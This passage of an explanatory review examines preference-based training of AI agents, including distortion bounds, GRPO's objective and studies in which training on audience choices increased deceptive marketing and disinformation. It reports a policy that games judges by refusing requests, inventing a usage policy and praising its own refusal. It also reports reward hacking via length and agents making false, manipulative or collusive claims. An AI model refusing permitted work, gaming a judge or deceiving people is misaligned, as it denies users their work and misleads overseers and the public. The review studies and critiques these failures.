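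An agent also sees information that the learner in the theorem lacks. If a request or a tool reply mentions a rail strike, the agent can learn to take the early train on strike days and the last train otherwise. It can learn this from rankings of individual trips, because the early train ranks higher on strike days. The problem remains for risks that the agent can't foresee from the request or its searches.

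Utility lost during training also matters little to the principal, because nobody takes the trips sampled during training. The damage comes from the final policy, and the proof applies to that policy too, because a learner that can't distinguish World 1 from World 2 during training has no better basis for choosing between them afterwards.

Finally, a judge's errors may not follow the noise formula. A language model that favours the first-listed plan, for example, makes errors unrelated to how much the plans differ in value. Using the same wrong temperature for every request would only rescale all the estimated differences. But if the judge is more reliable on some kinds of request than on others, the algorithm would overestimate the differences in value on those requests relative to the rest.

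### When principals disagree

With many principals, comparisons can mislead even if nothing is uncertain. Suppose an agent must give all its users the same kind of day trip. For 60% of users, a museum is worth 0.6 and a boat trip 0.5, while for the other 40%, the museum is worth 0 and the boat trip 1. If everyone picks their favourite, the museum wins 60% of comparisons, even though its average value is 0.36 and the boat trip's is 0.70.

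*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this loss with a concept from voting theory. The distortion of a training method is the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all possible populations of users. In this example, the ratio for a method that chose the museum would be 0.70/0.36, or 1.94.

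In the paper's model, each user chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry formula, with utilities between 0 and 1. The formula multiplies utility differences by a factor $\kappa$, which sets how reliably people pick what they value more. (The paper calls this factor $\beta$, the symbol used above for the KL penalty.) $\kappa$ is the inverse of the temperature in the regret results. If users pick their least favourite option over their favourite 1% of the time, $\kappa$ is about 4.6.

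At that level of noise, the boat wins. The 60% who slightly prefer the museum choose it only 61% of the time, while the other 40% almost always choose the boat, so the museum wins just 37% of comparisons. The museum wins a majority only when $\kappa$ exceeds about 16. Inconsistent choices can help the principals as a group because people with weak preferences split their votes.

Noise doesn't always reveal enough. Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

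$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

This is 1.08 for $\kappa=1$, about 2.34 for $\kappa=4.6$ and 5.0 for $\kappa=10$. The proof constructs a population in which every option beats every other half the time. With $\kappa=4.6$, 19% of users might value one special trip at 1 and all the others at 0, while 81% value the special trip at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. Even unlimited data can't identify the special trip, yet its average value is 0.187, about 2.3 times that of any other trip. If each user made several comparisons, a method could look for people who always choose the same trip, but the standard methods ignore who made which choice.

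### How training methods compare

The next table gives the distortion of the main methods when $\kappa$ is large. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) maximises the score of one Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to everyone's choices. DPO gives the same policy in this analysis. Nash learning instead looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats more than half the time.

| Method | No limit on drift from the reference policy | With a limit on KL divergence |
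|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | Between about $\kappa$ and $\kappa^2/4$ | At least exponential in $\kappa$, with no upper limit for some ways of choosing pairs |
| Nash learning | About $\kappa/2$ | About $\kappa/2$ |
| Lowest possible guarantee | About $\kappa/2$ | About $\kappa/2$ |

Without a limit on drift, RLHF chooses the option with the highest share of wins in the data, which voting theorists call the Borda winner. RRC similarly counts wins against fixed anchors, so the result also applies there if the judge's choices represent those of randomly selected users. It applies to Chatbot Arena too, because that leaderboard fits the same kind of model. The top-ranked language model could therefore be much less useful on average than another on the list.

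The exponential loss arises when the comparison data differ from what the policy can produce. Suppose nearly all users value a private tour at 1, a museum at 0.1 and a boat trip at 0, while one user in 5,000 values only the boat, at 1. With $\kappa=10$, the boat beats the tour slightly more often than the museum beats the tour, because the boat's few supporters choose it almost every time. If nearly all comparisons involve the tour, the reward model scores the boat above the museum. A policy that can't move far enough from the reference model to offer the tour then chooses the boat. The boat's average value is 500 times lower than the museum's.

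That example shows what could go wrong more than what is likely to, since the boat's lead over the museum is about 2 wins in 100,000 comparisons and would take millions of comparisons to detect. The mismatch behind it is realistic, though, because developers often train reward models on outputs from other language models. Ranking a policy's own rollouts against one another reduces the mismatch. Gölz and colleagues leave open how well RLHF does when the comparison pairs come from the reference policy.

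Nash learning avoids the problem because its policy must win at least half of its comparisons against every permitted alternative, including the one with the highest average utility. That alternative's average utility can therefore exceed the policy's by at most the factor in the formula. This favours rewarding wins, but the bound applies to the equilibrium, not to every policy reached during training. When training on win rates makes the policy rotate between strategies, the policy at any one step may be far from the equilibrium.

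### How far the distortion results apply to agents

The theorems assume that each comparison comes from a randomly chosen user. In ArenaRL and Tournament-GRPO, one language model makes every comparison, so the rankings reflect that model's preferences and contain no information about how users differ. A consistent judge also corresponds to a very large $\kappa$, where the guarantee is weakest. RRC's repeated voting raises the effective $\kappa$ further.

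The ratio also depends on where the utility scale starts. Applying the theorem to the two trains means rescaling values from −100 to 11 to the range from 0 to 1. The early train then scores 0.99 and the last train 0.90, a ratio of only 1.1, even though the family would lose everything they would have gained from the day by choosing the last train. A distortion near 1 is therefore reassuring only if the worst outcome on the scale isn't a disaster.

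The analysis treats each request separately and assumes that the policy can give the best response to every one, so it leaves out the trade-offs between requests that Whitfill and Slocum describe. It also measures a policy by average utility, which can be high even if some users do badly.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) addresses the last problem for services that know something about their users. Its algorithm learns one policy that gives different answers to different groups and achieves the same optimal bound within every group at once, even if the groups overlap. If the agent in the day-trip example can tell the two kinds of user apart, it can send 60% to the museum and 40% on the boat, for an average of 0.76, compared with 0.70 from offering everyone the boat.

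When almost everyone in a group shares a favourite that the policy can choose, the group's distortion approaches 1 as data accumulate. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, the original lower bound still holds. Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. An agent has far more than four possible outputs, and the developer must define the groups before training.

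### What GRPO does with exact utilities

Replacing ranks with accurate utilities would not be enough if the training algorithm then discarded their size. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, study how GRPO combines two sets of preferences, those in the rewards and those of the reference policy. They look for stationary policies, meaning policies that a further update would leave unchanged, and ignore clipping. Because advantages average zero, their condition simplifies to

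$$\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{1-\bar A(y)/\beta}$$

where $\bar A(y)$ is the average advantage that output $y$ earns in groups sampled from $\pi$, and $\beta$ is again the coefficient of the KL penalty. In groups of two, where the advantages are always +1 and −1, only the order of the rewards matters. The reward part of the objective is then the same as in Nash learning. In very large groups, the policy maximises its expected reward divided by the standard deviation of the rewards.

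This changes how a reward difference affects the policy. Suppose a request has two possible answers, the reference policy gives them equally often, and $\beta=0.04$. The table shows the ratio of better to worse answers that the policy ends up giving, if each answer's reward is fixed.

| Difference in reward | Expected reward minus KL penalty | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
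| 0.001 | 1.03 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 1 | 72 billion | 50 | 2,500 |

Under GRPO, a trivial difference between two answers changes the policy as much as a large one. When two answers are nearly equal, GRPO makes the worse one rare, whereas the usual KL objective would keep them about equally common. When the difference is large, GRPO leaves the worse answer more common than the usual objective would. This is because GRPO's penalty, as Vojnovic and Yun show, acts like the KL divergence in the reverse direction, which rises steeply when the policy stops producing answers that the reference policy often produces.

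The same standardisation can hide the risk of the last train. The next table assumes that half of each group takes the early train and half takes the last, and that the rewards are the family's exact utilities. A negative number means that GRPO makes choosing the early train less common.

| Group size | Average advantage of the early train |
|---|---|
| 2 | −0.80 |
| 8 | −0.52 |
| 16 | −0.27 |
| 32 | 0.00 |
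| 64 | 0.16 |
| Very large | 0.21 |

GRPO favours the last train with groups of eight or 16, the sizes used in most of the experiments on ranking, even though the rewards show exactly how bad a cancellation is. In 66% of groups of eight, every train runs, and each last-train plan gets +1 for being slightly better. When one train is cancelled, the advantage for that plan can't go below −2.65, whether the reward is −100 or −1,000,000. Larger groups help because most of them contain at least one cancellation.

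Dr. GRPO solves this problem by not dividing by the standard deviation. The early train then has the higher expected advantage at every group size, matching its higher average value. Vojnovic and Yun show that this change makes the reward part of the objective the same as in RLHF. However, it also lets a few requests with very large rewards dominate the updates, which standardisation and ranking prevent.

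### What cardinal information would repair

The most direct remedy is to train on how much a difference matters to people, using amounts like those that Whitfill and Slocum's annotators said they would pay. If $w$ is the amount for replacing answer $y$ with answer $y'$, the reward model learns to minimise

$$\big(r(x,y')-r(x,y)-w\big)^2$$

They prove that maximising this reward always finds the most preferred model, given enough such data and utilities that are linear in money. Their five annotators reported that stating an amount took roughly 6% to 10% longer than making a plain choice. A model trained on the amounts predicted the amounts for held-out answers with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone. Some of that advantage is unsurprising, since only the first model had seen amounts in training. But it also did better on outside tests such as Arena-Hard, which suggests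 that the amounts contain useful information.

The amounts were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum also adjust for differences between annotators by dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation. This is reasonable when the annotators all stand in for one developer, but with many principals it can remove the information that matters most. If museum supporters would typically pay 0.1 for the trip they prefer and boat supporters would pay 1, the division makes both preferences look equally strong, and the museum wins again.

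Without the division, richer users count for more because they can pay more for the same benefit. Willingness to pay therefore can't by itself determine how to weigh one principal against another, so someone has to decide on the weights. Comparisons remove the need for that decision only by giving every choice the same weight.

An agent's developer may not need precise amounts. In the train example, a rough estimate is enough to show that a night at the station is far more than nine times as bad as an extra hour in town is good. The developer could base that estimate on a rebooking fee, a hotel bill or a refund. The developer would also need to record results over many trips, because one successful trip is little evidence about a risk that occurs one time in ten.

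The training algorithm must then preserve the size of these differences both within and across requests. Converting the amounts to ranks, or standardising them within small groups, would lose that information. ODRPO's sum over score thresholds keeps more of it. A developer could also treat the worst outcomes separately, as RLRR does with its correctness check. For example, the developer could give a plan that risks stranding the family a penalty that no number of wins can offset.

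## Training to win an audience's choice: sales, elections and social media

Customers, voters and social media users choose between competing texts, and a developer can train an agent on those choices. The agent's principal is the seller, the candidate or the person posting, and the people choosing are a third party. El and Zou (2025) simulated this training in *Moloch's Bargain*. The trained models' texts were chosen more often, and in most cases they also contained more unsupported or inflammatory claims.

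### How choices became training data

El and Zou trained two openly available models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 8 billion parameters each. The models wrote one-paragraph pitches for Amazon products, short speeches for US congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source.

Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, served as the audience. It role-played a series of characters, each with a short biography, and chose between two texts as each one. The two sample biographies in the paper describe Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*, so the audience wasn't a sample of ordinary shoppers.

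In the first training method, rejection fine-tuning, the model writes competing versions of a text, the audience votes, and the model learns to imitate the winner. Training leaves out the losing versions, so it doesn't directly discourage them. The second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what audience members thought of the competing texts. Neither method uses GRPO, which El and Zou leave for future work.

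GPT-4o checked each text for misconduct by answering a yes-or-no question, called a probe. Two probes test for "disinformation", defined as any number or quantitative claim that isn't in the source. The others test for deceptive sales practices, populist language and encouragement of unsafe behaviour.

### Gains and harms

The paper's summary reports that sales rose 6.3% with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, vote share rose 4.9% with 22.3% more disinformation, and engagement rose 7.5% with 188.6% more disinformation. These figures match the detailed results, but the gains and harms are on different scales.

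The table shows the gains and harms for each model and method. Gains are percentage points above an even split, so a gain of 6.3 means that the audience chose the trained model's pitch over the untrained model's about 56.3% of the time. Total sales can't rise, because every simulated customer has to buy one of the two products. Harms are relative changes in the share of texts that a probe flagged, and that share was usually small.

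| Setting and probe | Model and method | Gain (points) | Flagged before (%) | Flagged after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, deception | Qwen, rejection | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| | Qwen, text feedback | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| | Llama, rejection | 6.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| | Llama, text feedback | 5.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen, rejection | 2.4 | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| | Qwen, text feedback | 3.0 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
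| | Llama, rejection | 4.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| | Llama, text feedback | 4.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen, rejection | 5.4 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| | Qwen, text feedback | 7.5 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| | Llama, rejection | 2.8 | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| | Llama, text feedback | 2.4 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Two of the three pairs of headline figures combine results from different training runs, and only the social media pair comes from a single model and method. The 6.3-point sales gain comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, where deception rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise in deception comes from Llama with text feedback. In elections, the 4.9-point gain comes from Llama and the 22.3% rise from Qwen.

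In one sales example, the text-feedback model advertised a watch case made of "soft and flexible silicone", although the product description didn't mention silicone. In a post about a bombing in Quetta, it changed the reported death toll from at least 78 to 80.

The sales figures also show why a seller might accept the harm. Suppose 100 shoppers each see a different pitch and each sale earns 10 euros. Text feedback brings Llama's seller 5.9 extra sales, worth 59 euros, and 0.3 extra deceptive pitches. The seller loses money only if each deceptive pitch costs it more than about 180 euros in refunds, fines or lost trust. If a rival trains its own model equally well, the extra sales disappear but the extra deception remains. The name "Moloch" refers to a 2014 essay by Scott Alexander about such traps, as Language Log's post *"Moloch's bargain"?* (2025) explains. The experiments didn't let rivals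 retrain against one another, so they don't show this happening.

### How reliable the misconduct figures are

Each result comes from three runs, and the spacing of the reported percentages implies about 1,024 texts per run. For Llama's sales pitches, the probe flagged 18, 26 and 26 texts before training and 28, 26 and 26 after training with text feedback. The reported 14.0% rise is a difference of ten texts in about 3,000, which chance could easily produce, and nearly all of it is due to one low count before training. By contrast, Qwen's flagged social media posts rose from 51 to 147, with little variation between runs. A commenter on Language Log complained of "spurious precision" in the 188.6% figure reported for this rise, but the complaint fits the 14.0% figure better.

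El and Zou checked each probe by hand on ten texts it had flagged and ten it hadn't. Four of the probes scored about 0.9 on F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and the probe for unsafe encouragement scored 0.75. Twenty texts are too few to test a probe for behaviour this rare, because even a probe that is right about all ten harmless texts could have a false-alarm rate as high as 26%, far above most of the rates in the table.

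The probes also measure something narrower than their names suggest. They count a true statistic that the model remembers from elsewhere as disinformation, but not a false claim without numbers. The sales probe checks whether a text recommends or justifies deceptive conduct, which is an odd way to test whether the pitch itself is deceptive.

El and Zou repeated the experiments with audience members described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The next table gives the average change in flagged texts across both models and both methods.

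| Probe | Audience with biographies | Audience with demographic profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, deception | +29.1% | +18.0% |
| Elections, populism | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Elections, disinformation | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Social media, disinformation | +71.1% | +9.2% |
| Social media, unsafe encouragement | +22.1% | −5.7% |

Election gains were larger with the second audience, but disinformation didn't rise on average. Misconduct increased in 18 of 20 combinations of model, method and probe with the first audience and in 13 of 20 with the second. The evidence is therefore stronger for more populist language than for more disinformation.

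El and Zou also asked 38 people to compare pitches that Llama wrote before and after training with text feedback. The participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated audience's 55.9%. The significance test overstates the certainty of this result because it treats all 925 answers as independent, although each person gave about 24 of them. The comparison also doesn't show whether people preferred the trained model's pitches because of deceptive claims.

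ICML, a machine-learning conference, has listed the paper by El and Zou for 2026. No one seems to have directly replicated the study yet, and the most relevant evidence comes from experiments with other designs.

### What caused the harm

Three explanations are possible. Relative feedback might cause the harm by rewarding whatever beats a rival. The audience might be a poor judge because it can't tell true claims from false ones. Or any further training on persuasive text might make a model less careful. El and Zou can't separate these explanations because they didn't train on absolute scores from the same audience or on texts picked at random.

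A short calculation shows why random selection matters. Suppose a share $q$ of a model's posts contains an invented number, and such a post beats one without an invented number with probability $w$. Among the winners of random pairs, the share is

$$q'=q^2+2q(1-q)w$$

If invented numbers don't affect the choice, $w$ is ½ and the share stays the same. A 14% rise, like the one in Llama's sales pitches, requires a $w$ of only about 0.57. Even if invented numbers always won, the share couldn't quite double. Qwen's share on social media rose to 2.4 times its starting value with rejection fine-tuning, so if each training example was the winner of one pair, imitating the winners can't fully explain the increase. The model may have learned a more general style in which numbers are common.

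Other results in the paper suggest that winning and misconduct do not always rise together. Qwen's flagged sales pitches rose from 28 to 44 while its win rate barely changed, and Llama's social media posts won more often while their disinformation fell. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) found that truthfulness can fall without any contest, after fine-tuning models on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It found a similar decline with ordinary Reddit posts.

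Relative feedback isn't necessary for this kind of harm either. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested 17 language models on 707 political issues and found that training for persuasiveness systematically lowered factual accuracy. The objective was to persuade people, not to beat a rival's text. Comparisons may still make the harm worse. If both pitches are deceptive, rejection fine-tuning imitates one of them, whereas an absolute score would let the developer reject both.

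Competition can also bring out dishonesty without training. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents bid for a client's business. The agents knew their own limitations, but the client didn't. Even without permission to deceive, six models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of single-round sessions. When agents were allowed to deceive and could revise their written strategy after a session, one model's win rate rose from 12% to 56%, and it made more false claims.

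But more successful agents don't always lie more. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied 2,583 emails between agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses. Nobody had trained the agents to win this competition, and their instructions set a profit goal but gave no rules about honesty. Even so, the researchers classified 12.6% of the emails as false, manipulative, threatening or collusive. More successful models didn't behave worse.

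The uninformed audience is the most plausible common factor. In the sales simulation, the customer is told to read two texts and pick one, so inventing a silicone case carries no penalty. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know more and punish fabrication. A direct test would vary whether the audience chooses or gives scores, and whether it sees the original product description. Together with a run on randomly selected texts, this test would separate the explanations. It would need fairly little compute, since each training run took only one or two hours on a single graphics processor.

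### Real clicks and language model judges

Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a reward model on real choices. They paired past advertisements that differed only in their text and labelled the one with the higher click-through rate as the winner. The resulting model ranked similar texts better than one trained to predict the click-through rate itself, which supports using comparisons.

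In a ten-week trial with 34,849 advertisers, the trained model raised the click-through rate by 6.7%, from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%, compared with a model trained only to imitate good advertisements. The main results cover clicks and how much advertisers used the tool, but not truthfulness. Unlike the simulated sellers, advertisers had to approve each text before it ran. Clicks are only a proxy even for what the advertiser wants. Jiang and colleagues would have preferred to measure purchases, but these were too rare to give a stable signal.

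They also had to add a length penalty, because the model tended to write overly long advertisements. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes writing style, particularly length, as what policies exploit most often. Correcting for one preference can lead a model to exploit another. When *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained a model with a small judge, the model learned to write long, repetitive replies, and a reward based on length led to other tricks.

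An exploit can also work on much stronger judges than the one used in training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate it. Policies trained with judges that didn't reason first received rising rewards from those judges but falling scores from the large model. Policies trained with reasoning judges received high scores from both, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that the policies were exploiting the judges.

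One of these policies, based on Llama 8B, learned to refuse the user's request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and add an assessment praising the refusal. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, it still beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. Comparisons didn't cause the problem, since the policy was trained on scores given to each response separately. But the problem wasn't apparent from its win rate in later comparisons. Policies trained with pairwise reasoning judges also outscored much larger models on the same benchmark.

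### Rubrics, factual checks and other judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues gave their non-reasoning judges rubrics (lists of criteria) written by the large model, but the large model still rated the resulting policies poorly. Policies scored higher when the judge reasoned more, but the scores came from a model that the policies had learned to deceive.

Using different judges for training and testing helps when they have different weaknesses. The tricks in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* were less effective against Claude Opus 4.5, which was not used in training. The invented refusals, however, worked on both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. Developers can look for such shared weaknesses before training with the 1,203 pairs of answers in *HARVE* (2026). In each pair, the worse answer has the same length and structure as the better one but adds a flaw such as false authority or flattery.

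Factual checks address the missing information more directly. *Interactor* (2026) rewards advertisements for being consistent with the page they link to, and its automatic check agreed with human annotators on more than 80% of 200 examples. This agreement doesn't show that training made the model more honest. Even a check against a known answer needs testing, because *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that language model judges sometimes accept an empty opening such as "Solution" as a correct answer.

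Li and colleagues made their check harder to fool by having a language model list the factual claims in an email and ordinary code compare them with the simulation's records. They had to leave out claims about an agent's current cash balance, which changed during the day, so the check flagged too many honest statements. A seller could check claims about materials, prices and delivery times the same way, but not a vague phrase such as "high-quality materials".

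*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model for honesty made it lie less often, while 50 steps of GRPO produced no clear change.

A developer who wants to keep training on an audience's choices could remove texts that fail a factual check before the audience votes. If the check caught 80% of posts with invented numbers and the model otherwise behaved the same, the share of such posts from Qwen after text feedback would fall from 4.8% to about 1%. But the posts with invented numbers that the check missed could still win votes, so training might make them more common. The developer would need a second check, kept out of training, to detect such an increase.
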